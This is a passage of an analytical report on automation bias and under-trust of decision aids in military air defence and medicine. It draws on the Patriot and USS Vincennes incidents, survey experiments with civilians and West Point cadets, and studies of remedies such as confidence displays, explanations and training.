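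It is less clear that the operators were biased. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". It criticised the system's software, displays and protocols as badly suited to the mission. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not the operator. Much of the Patriot case fits that description. A rule designed for ballistic missiles is dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. If only 2% of all tracks were hostile and a ship's crew fired on every track that the track aid labelled hostile, they would shoot at nearly four harmless aircraft for every attacker.

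### Neglected aids in medicine and auditing

Under-trust rarely causes an accident to investigate, so most of the evidence for it comes from counts of how often people use an aid. Sieck and Arkes (2005) collected several such counts in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*.

In 1987, Corey and Merenstein published a formula to help emergency doctors recognise acute heart disease. At the time, hospitals were admitting about a quarter of a million people without heart disease to coronary care each year. The formula combined four facts from the patient's history with three from an electrocardiogram, and its predicted probabilities closely matched how often patients had the disease. Doctors had to use it during part of the research, but when it became optional in the same emergency room, they used it for only 2.8% of patients.

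In a 1991 study of auditors rating bonds, only 2 of 91 consistently used a simple formula based on three financial ratios. The Ottawa Ankle Rule is a short test for deciding whether an ankle may be broken. In a survey of US emergency doctors published in 2001, 96% knew of the rule, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

These figures measure use, which is not quite the same as under-trust. A doctor who had worked with the heart formula for months might have learned to weigh the same seven facts without it. "Consistently" is also a strict standard for the auditors, since an auditor who used the formula on most bonds would not meet it. Even so, 2.8% is so low that many of the doctors must have seen little value in the aid.

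The benefit of an aid is hard to see in a single case. In an example from Sieck and Arkes, an aid is right 87% of the time and a doctor 74%. Over 1,000 patients, a doctor who ignores the aid makes 130 more mistakes than the aid would, but the doctor can't tell during any one visit whether ignoring it is a mistake. Some aids also take extra effort to use, and some professionals feel that leaving a judgment to a formula neglects their duty.

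Sieck and Arkes tested another cause, overconfidence. They asked students to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and offered them an equation that was right 77% of the time. The students seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and greatly overrated their own accuracy. In an earlier experiment, people had to pick which of three baseball players had won an award, and the researchers told them that a simple rule would be right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball were more confident, but they used the rule less and did worse. In navies, the most experienced officers may likewise be the quickest to set aside an aid that is more accurate than they are.

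### How much one visible error should matter

People distrust an AI system more after a failure, even if it is normally very reliable, according to research cited in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). This fits Tseng and Fogg's finding that small errors do disproportionate harm to credibility.

Whether the reaction is excessive depends on what the user already knows. Over open ocean, the track aid was 93.0% accurate in a trial of 1,000 tracks, so one more error there lowers the estimate only to 92.9%. An officer who stopped trusting the aid because of that error would clearly be overreacting.

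Nobody has tested the aid in the strait, so one error there is much stronger evidence about how well it works. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 90% chance that the aid works as well there as in the trial and a 10% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' theorem, one wrong label lowers the 90% to 56%, and five correct labels would then raise it to 97%. It is therefore reasonable for the officer to lose much of their trust after the first error, but that trust should recover if correct labels follow. An officer who switches the aid off never sees those labels.

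Users also notice the aid's errors more easily than their own. If the officer overrules a correct "hostile" label and the aircraft flies away, nobody learns that the aid was right.

### USS Vincennes and the claim that AEGIS identified the airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried AEGIS, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Writers now often cite the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also say the system identified it as civilian.

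The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that claim. In comments published with it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that AEGIS was "never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The system's recordings showed an aircraft that climbed throughout and sent only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send. This data gave the crew reason to doubt that the aircraft was attacking, but did not identify it as an airliner. The crew had entered the "F-14" label in the system themselves.

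That label came from a misread signal. An operator had pointed a device that reads identification codes at the airfield where the airliner took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. He announced that the plane was an F-14, and most of the team accepted this. One officer jumped up and suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

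In the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, but according to the ship's data it was above 12,000 feet and still climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people who gave him the reports.

This differs from algorithm aversion, because the adviser trusted his colleagues and never looked at the system's altitude reading. The operator who announced the F-14 made a mistake closer to the opposite, because he believed a device without checking where he had pointed it. There may also have been over-trust on another ship. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, writes that the captain of the frigate USS Sides judged the contact to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that AEGIS gave Vincennes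 a better picture than his own.

The sources disagree about the false report of a descent. Medical experts told the investigators that stress may have led the crew to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also suggested that someone might have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. Cox instead attributes the error to a reused track number. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given 4474 to a US Navy jet far to the south-east. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer accurately described the jet, which was descending at 450 knots.

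The investigators concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but their timeline shows that an operator on Vincennes briefly selected track 4474 when its speed was 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at about 445 to 450 knots, when its actual speed was about 380. This fits Cox's account but does not prove it. If he is right, the system was partly at fault because it reused track numbers during a battle, and trusting it more would not have helped.

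Knowing the correct altitude might also not have saved the airliner. The investigators thought that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. The Vincennes case is weak evidence that people reject machines that are more accurate than they are, though it is good evidence that a crew under stress can overlook correct data on its own screens.

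### Nine thousand adults in nine countries

Case studies can't show how common either failure is. Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

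In most rounds, participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their initial answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

The main result was that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with moderate experience and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

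Other factors had effects of similar size. People who got none of the practice rounds right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of those who got all five right. Switching after AI advice rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds. Describing the AI as extensively tested added about 1.7 points on average. The description had a larger effect on people who got every practice round right. They switched about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one still in testing.

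These rates understate how often people switched when the adviser disagreed with them. If the advice was right half the time at random, it would contradict a person's first answer in about half the rounds. Few people would switch when the adviser agreed with them, so switching in 20–25% of all rounds means switching in roughly 40–50% of disagreements.

The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than the researchers suggest, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches 25% of the time relies on the AI more than someone who switches 16% of the time, but may make better decisions. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it was sensible to accept help from a supposedly tested system. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the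 survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice better. Their accuracy in deciding when to switch rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### West Point cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they counted how often people changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer.

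| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The adjusted figures are more useful because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error of commission, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Yet the two groups had almost the same trust scores, which is further evidence that scores on a general trust questionnaire predict behaviour poorly.

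The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary statistics, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

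Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion (rejecting correct AI advice) in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure, 229 of 516 rounds, is doubtful. The 516 rounds match the total number of easy AI rounds that 236 cadets would have played, including those in which the AI agreed with them. The AI was right in about 260 of these rounds. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, they had already given the right answer in about 200 of the 260 and had nothing to change. Most of the 229 "rejections" were therefore probably cases of agreement. The study provides useful evidence about people who follow wrong advice but little about how many refuse good advice.

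It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, which alone gives a person good reason to resist bad advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar to many people.

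The cadets were volunteers (45% of those invited) who earned a little course credit. They had never commanded in war, and no lives depended on their judgments of the pictures. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had missed. An officer on a long watch with an aid that seldom gives alerts may be more prone to such errors.

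There is even less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment in the US military, *AI, trust, and the war room*, which used a conjoint design, in which people judge invented examples whose features vary. They summarise his research, including an earlier study of cadets, as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how commanders should use and oversee it. Such research measures which systems people say they would accept, but not whether they would notice a wrong label when tired. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their own experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people in mid-career or later.

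### Which failure costs more

Public debate concentrates on over-trust. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and a draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls on states to detect and correct it. Kahn and colleagues attribute this emphasis partly to AI's tendency to make plausible errors. People also blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, even when the results are equally bad. Leaving an aid unused doesn't trigger the kind of official review that followed the Patriot shootdowns.

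Under-trust can do just as much damage, as the track aid shows. The table gives the number of mistakes in 1,000 tracks, half of them hostile, for an officer who is right 80% of the time without the aid.

| | Makes the best use of the labels | Follows every label | Ignores every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, aid right 93% of the time | 61 | 70 | 200 |
| Strait, aid right 75% of the time | 160 | 250 | 200 |

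Over open ocean, an officer who never questions the aid makes nine more mistakes than the best possible user, while one who ignores it makes 139 more. In the strait, always trusting the aid adds 90 mistakes and always ignoring it adds 40. Which failure causes more mistakes therefore depends mainly on whether the aid or the officer is more accurate in those conditions.

The cadets' resistance to wrong advice was useful in an experiment where half the advice was wrong, but it would not always be. For example, a cadet who is right 77% of the time alone and never changes an answer will still be right 77% of the time when using an aid that is right 93% of the time.

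The strongest reason to worry more about over-trust than under-trust is that an aid repeats its mistakes on every ship that uses it. One officer's distrust harms one watch, but if every ship trusts the aid and an enemy finds a weakness in it, they all fail together. If all 200 attackers switch to the airliner route, where the track aid does badly, crews that follow every label miss 120 of them, as in the earlier example. Crews that ignore the aid miss 40, provided they still recognise 80% of attackers on that route.

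Under-trust is probably the greater danger with a well-tested aid in familiar conditions, but over-trust becomes the greater danger when conditions change and nobody has noticed. The planning aid has no measured error rate, so a commander does not know which row of the table applies to it.

### Time pressure, workload and stakes

Time pressure tends to push people towards whichever choice takes the least effort. When the aid has already put a label on the screen, that choice is to accept it. If checking a track properly takes 20 seconds, an officer with eleven tracks and one minute can check three and must take the other eight on trust. Following the aid took even less effort in Patriot's automatic mode, since a crew could let the system fire by doing nothing. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's survey had the same effect on a small scale, but they combined time limits with hidden features,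 so the two causes are hard to separate.

When using the aid takes extra work, pressure instead makes people less likely to use it. A doctor in a busy emergency room can skip a formula that needs seven inputs. On Vincennes, the captain was directing a gun battle with small boats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel over. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. His large screens did not show altitude, so he had to check another display or ask someone, and he relied on what people told him. The crew might have used the system's data if the word "ascending" had been next to the aircraft's symbol, an improvement the chairman of the Joint Chiefs later suggested.

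Workload also affects what people notice while an aid is silent. The students in the flight simulator had to steer throughout, and those with the monitor missed far more of the unannounced events than those without it. They watched the gauges less, but they did not steer measurably better or find the work easier.

The effect of high stakes on trust in a machine should depend on which mistake people fear, although high stakes are often said to make people more careful with machines, and Horowitz and Kahn summarise research on algorithm aversion that way. If missing an attacker is ten times as bad as sending a fighter to look at a harmless aircraft, an officer should send one whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds about 9%. When 2% of aircraft are hostile, a "hostile" label is right 21% of the time, so it is enough to justify sending the fighter. If the choice is whether to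 fire, and destroying an airliner is five times as bad as missing an attacker, the chance must exceed 83%, so the officer should refuse to fire on the basis of the same label. An evaluator who recorded only the refusal might mistake it for under-trust.

The crew of Vincennes was very worried about missing an attacker. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Standing orders required crews to treat unidentified aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the false F-14 report, because the aircraft would have kept that designation. If so, the orders contributed more to the airliner being shot down than the crew's trust or distrust of AEGIS did.

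## Correcting too much or too little trust

A navy can try to change how often its officers follow the track aid, or it can help them choose which labels to follow. The first is easier, but it helps only officers who are known to trust the aid too much or too little. Encouraging officers to follow the aid more often helps someone who ignores it over open ocean, but makes things worse for someone who already accepts its wrong labels in the strait. Most of the remedies that researchers have tested make people more or less likely to follow advice in general, and only a few help them tell right advice from wrong.

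### Telling officers how reliable the aid is

The easiest remedy is to tell officers how often the aid is right. An accurate figure should reduce both over-trust and under-trust, but the results are mixed. Knowing the figure was enough to correct the trust of soldiers with the rifle-mounted aid, but not that of people in the dot experiments. In the first experiment by Sieck and Arkes, students knew that the equation for judging jurors' views was right 77% of the time, but in the final test they looked at its prediction for only 30% to 43% of the jurors.

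Comparing people's accuracy with an AI's overall accuracy can also exaggerate under-trust. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50%, which looks like severe under-trust when compared with 76%. But the researchers' figures imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 cases where it disagreed with a student. Always following it in those cases would have given 52% correct answers, compared with the students' 50%.

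The track aid, too, is right less often when the officer disagrees with it. It is right 93% of the time overall, but in the 200-track exercise it was right in 37 of 48 disagreements, or 77%. In the strait, where the aid is right 75% of the time and the officer 80%, the aid would be right in only about 43% of disagreements if their errors are independent. An officer deciding whether to overrule a label needs the figures for disagreements more than the overall one.

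### Showing confidence case by case

A confidence figure beside each label gives the officer a reason to accept some labels and question others. Spain and Bliss tested this in 2009, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, with 41 students who searched simulated radar images for a hidden target. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid gave the chance of a target as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were accurate. With clear images, the students reported a target in about 8 of every 24 images when the figure was 25%, 13 when it was 50% and 18 when it was 75%.

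The students also raised more false alarms. At 75% confidence, they reported a target in 63% of the empty images, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Someone who knows that three in four images contain a target should accept more false alarms, although Spain and Bliss liken the increase to automation bias. The averages imply that the students were right about 70% of the time at 75% confidence. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always reported a target, so they may have relied too little on the aid's confidence figure.

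Describing the same aid differently also changed how often students reported a target. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students who believed it was highly advanced reported a target in 20 of 24 images, while those who believed it was obsolete did so in 18.

Later studies suggest that confidence figures change how much people rely on advice more dependably than they improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence advice more readily but decided no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate, so it reduced over-trust but increased under-trust.

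In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students each attempted ten hard visual puzzles. Without help they got 25% right. With an AI that was right on six of the ten, they got between 54% and 61%. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did best, but with 20 students in each group the lead could easily be luck. The researchers then applied a rule to that group's answers, taking the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next and otherwise keeping the student's. This scored 69.5%, but they worked out the rule from the same answers, so it may do less well with new people.

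The rule depends on the aid being less confident when it is wrong. In a third experiment, on verbal logic, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than people who saw only its answers.

The layout of the display also matters when an officer has little time. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the software's confidence in each target's identity on a military map. Users understood the situation better when a label always displayed the probability than when they had to hover over a dot to see it, though the trial was small.

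### Showing the underlying data

Officers who can see the radar record behind a label have a chance of catching the aid's mistakes. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) tested this idea on students who had to close a school if at least six inches of snow would fall. The forecaster's advice led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Some forecasts came with a map and readings of temperature, humidity and air pressure.

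In the first experiment, with 208 students, the data agreed with the forecast even when the forecast was wrong. Seeing the data lowered the students' accuracy by an amount that would take someone from 70% correct to about 62%. The data gave them reasons to disagree with the forecast but no way to spot its errors. In the second experiment, with 163 students, the data contradicted the wrong forecasts. The students followed the forecaster less often but were no more accurate, so they must have rejected some correct forecasts as well as wrong ones. Several said the data confused them. Most students still preferred forecasts with data.

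An older result is more encouraging. Short cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which making automation more transparent cut errors by about one standard deviation on average, and by less than half a standard deviation when the automation failed. That analysis pooled raw data with explanations and confidence ratings, so it does not show that raw data alone would help. A trained officer should also read a radar record better than a student reads a weather map after a few practice trials. A navy needs to know whether the record looks different when the label is wrong. An altitude trace might expose a mistaken label on a climbing airliner, but not on one that descends towards the ship as it comes in to land.

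### Giving explanations

Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy, mostly with disappointing results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments on explainable AI (XAI). People did better with explained advice than with no advice, but adding an explanation helped little compared with giving the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

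Fluent explanations from language models have not solved the problem of too much or too little trust. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right roughly 70% of the time. It gave its prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not measurably differ between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

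Other experiments broadly fit this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70% to 75% but made no clear difference to how often they followed wrong advice, so the explanations mainly reduced under-trust. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made the students more confident but no more accurate.

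The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues had very different results. It used ten hard questions from the American law-school admission test, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six correctly. Each group had 20 students.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
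| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations reduced both over-trust and under-trust, and the students who saw them were the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%. Explanations by human experts helped far less. Even the students with the best explanations missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The improvement from the AI's explanations conflicts with most earlier evidence, including the older experiment on law-school questions, but this experiment, with ten questions and 20 students in each group, is too small to overturn that evidence.

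The AI's explanations may have helped here but not with the visual puzzles because they were easier to check here. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can test a verbal argument line by line against the question, but has to turn a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues note that they cannot isolate the cause because their experiments also used different AI models and kinds of explanation.

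By this reasoning, the track aid should give reasons that an officer can verify at a glance, such as "no airliner code, descending for two minutes". A reason like "resembles earlier attacks" would make the label more convincing without helping the officer check it. A staff can also check a planning aid's fuel arithmetic, but not its prediction of what the enemy will do.

Another approach is to give the user something to compare. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that showing similar past cases, or evidence both for and against a diagnosis, helped more consistently than highlighting parts of an image. Two of the most relevant studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

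### Judging before the advice appears

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Checklists in aviation and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine are examples. With a decision aid, the simplest version hides the advice until the user has committed to an answer.

In one-off decisions, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But three of them failed to reduce bias in a study of psychiatric risk decisions with 373 participants, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the steps that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

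Committing to an answer before seeing the aid's may also strengthen under-trust, because people then have an answer of their own to defend. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who were least confident in their initial answer adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, while the most confident did so 36% of the time. This difference is sensible if confident people are usually right, but committing first would give an overconfident officer a stronger reason to reject good labels.

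The danger with a planning aid is that a staff will repair its draft when they should have started again. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022), 247 people checked truck routes proposed by four software "bots", whose plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score. People trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, but their final plans were still worse whenever the bot's plan was imperfect. Those who claimed to know most about algorithms trusted the bots more and did worse.

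Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the proposed routes, staying too close to them. However, nobody in the experiment planned without a bot, and a bad draft also leaves more to fix, so the results do not show that a bad draft is worse than none. Sketching a plan before opening the aid's is still an easy precaution for a staff with a few hours, but an officer with eleven tracks and one minute has no time for it.

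### Meeting failures in training

Trainers can include tracks that the aid gets wrong, so that officers learn what its mistakes look like. If the aid often mislabels helicopters, an officer might learn more from a few dozen helicopter tracks than from a reliability figure. Researchers have hardly tested whether this works. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included feedback on whether decisions were right, and none compared people who got it with people who did not.

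Seeing failures can also sharply reduce trust in a good aid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Short's students, who saw the true snowfall after every decision, overestimated how often the 90% forecaster was wrong. In the truck experiment, trust declined over the four scenarios regardless of how good the bot was.

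A trainer therefore has to keep officers from overestimating how often the aid fails. An officer would have to judge about 570 tracks to see 40 of the track aid's mistakes at their normal rate. Packing those 40 into 100 tracks saves time but makes the aid look only 60% accurate. The trainer should explain that the session contains extra mistakes, then finish with a run of tracks in which mistakes occur at the normal rate.

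### Feedback on the officer's own overconfidence

Sieck and Arkes, who suspected that overconfidence makes people neglect good aids, tried three times to reduce it.

In their first experiment, with 114 students, some learned each juror's real opinion during 120 practice cases. This feedback did not reduce their overconfidence in the test that followed or make them more willing to consult the equation. Students later estimated that they had been right in 49% to 61% of the cases where they had gone against the equation, which was 24 to 37 percentage points too high.

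The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, added a graph comparing each person's confidence with their accuracy, but the graph had no effect. Another group had to stop every 40 cases and ask themselves whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They consulted the equation more often in the later test but remained just as overconfident.

In the third, 75 students first judged 60 jurors without the equation. Half of them then saw the graph and had to answer questions from memory about how confident they had been, how accurate they had been, and how much they should adjust. They could not continue until they answered correctly. When the equation became available, this group consulted it for 68% of the jurors and was right 68% of the time, while the other group consulted it for 48% and was right 64% of the time. The gap between confidence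 and accuracy was 6 points in the group that saw the graph and 10 points in the other.

The equation was right in about 74% of new cases, so the students still gained less from it than they could have. They also took the test straight after the feedback, and on a ship the effect would need to last for months. This remedy corrects only under-trust, so it could do harm with an aid that is less accurate than its user.

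### The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme

The Stark and Vincennes incidents led the US Navy to begin this programme, known as TADMUS. The Navy chose to help officers understand what was happening and to leave the decision to fire with them. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains this choice using a study of 14 real incidents involving commanders on AEGIS cruisers. The study identified 183 decisions. In 103 of them, officers were working out what was going on, which they did about 87% of the time by recognising a familiar pattern and otherwise by piecing together a story that fitted the evidence. The other 80 decisions were about what to do, and officers compared several options in only 5% of those, so an aid that ranked options would have supported a step they seldom took.

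The prototype therefore plotted each aircraft's speed, altitude, course and range over time, and showed the reach of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's. With the displays then in use, an officer who wanted to know whether an aircraft was descending had to remember its earlier altitude and subtract the current one, perhaps while following three or four aircraft at once. Hutchins and colleagues blame the lack of such a record for the crew's failure to notice that the airliner was climbing. The new display also reminded officers which actions were due.

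To set a baseline, six pairs of experienced officers worked through four 25-minute scenarios, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest, on simulated versions of the existing displays. Hutchins and colleagues report seeing the effects of limited memory and divided attention both in these tests and in evaluations of the new aid. They predict that the aid will reduce mental arithmetic, leave officers with less to remember and help them use their attention better. The 1996 paper is therefore stronger evidence that officers needed this kind of help than that the display prevented mistakes.

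The design removes one source of over-trust, because an officer cannot copy a label that the display does not give. But it also loses the label's accuracy. Over open ocean, a better display would have to raise the officer's accuracy from 80% to 93% to match the track aid. The Navy's approach suits planning better, since nobody has shown that a planning aid's recommendations are more reliable than a staff's judgment.

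### Army and Navy rules for automatic air defence

Doctrine and training influence every operator at once. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS, two systems with similar automatic functions that the services chose to use differently.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft | Automatic or manual | Automatic or manual; several qualified sailors take part |
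| Firing without a human command | The default in guidance from 2002 | A separate setting, in a service that prefers human decisions |
| Who can stop an automatic engagement | A human user | A human user |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | Stressed that equipment can fail and that operators are responsible |

Patriot's operators could override the system in 2003 but had little practice deciding when to do so. Authority to override is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, and a navy that wants officers to question the track aid has to give them practice doing so.

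The Navy's scepticism had limits too. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that their identification equipment might be faulty and advised them to have other units look at the contact. But if time was short and they received no correct reply, they were to assume the aircraft was hostile.

This comparison cannot show which doctrine is safer. Patriot crews had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for judgment, and nobody has set out error rates for the two systems under similar conditions. The reviews Kahn and colleagues describe also followed disasters. The researchers recommend that organisations review their policies regularly as the technology changes. For the track aid, someone from outside the ship could examine a random sample of accepted and rejected labels every month, including those that caused no harm.

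Airbus software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's lets a determined pilot override them. Kahn and colleagues consider either approach workable if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to crews. Boeing did not adequately explain new flight-control software on the 737 Max, and two of the aircraft crashed. A navy that changes the conditions under which the track aid may act automatically should retrain its officers before the new version goes to sea.

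### Choosing a remedy for two officers

Suppose testers give two officers 200 tracks each. Both officers judge each track before they see the aid's label, and both are right 80% of the time without the aid. Officer A, who works in the strait, follows the aid too often, while Officer B, who works over open ocean, follows it too seldom.

| | Officer A, strait | Officer B, open ocean |
|---|---|---|
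| Right labels accepted after a wrong first answer | 27 of 30 | 9 of 37 |
| Wrong labels accepted after a right first answer | 32 of 40 | 2 of 11 |
| Final answers right | 155 | 167 |
| Right if the officer ignored the aid | 160 | 160 |
| Right if the officer always followed the aid | 150 | 186 |

To encourage Officer B to accept more of the aid's labels, the testers should show B the aid's record in disagreements, then use the third form of feedback from Sieck and Arkes, with questions that B must answer from memory. If B then accepted 30 of the 37 right labels and 9 of the 11 wrong ones, the score would rise to 181, even though B would be no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

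Reducing Officer A's trust across the board would barely help. If A accepted only 40% of all conflicting labels, right or wrong, the score would go from 155 to 156. A has to become more selective. Accepting 24 of the 30 right labels and 16 of the 40 wrong ones would raise the score to 168. Having A judge first is unlikely to be enough, because A did that in the exercise and still gave way to the aid. Showing A brief reasons that can be checked against the radar record, along with the aid's 43% success rate in these disagreements, is more promising.

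To test whether either remedy worked, the testers should repeat the exercise with fresh tracks and include similar officers who received no remedy, since practice alone may change behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. If Officer A accepted 16 wrong labels instead of 32, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance, but a drop to 28 could be due to chance.

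*Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tests an aid that gives explanations only when the user's trust is low, adds over-reliance and under-reliance into one score. Such a score can hide an improvement if it adds percentages instead of counts of mistakes. For Officer B, the sum of the percentages would worsen from 94 to 101, because B would now accept most of the few wrong labels. But the total number of mistakes would fall from 30 to 16, which matches the gain in accuracy.

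Officer B should also repeat the exercise with tracks from the strait. If B also accepted four in five conflicting labels there, B would get 152 tracks right, eight fewer than by ignoring the aid. The feedback would then have led B to trust the aid too much instead of too little.
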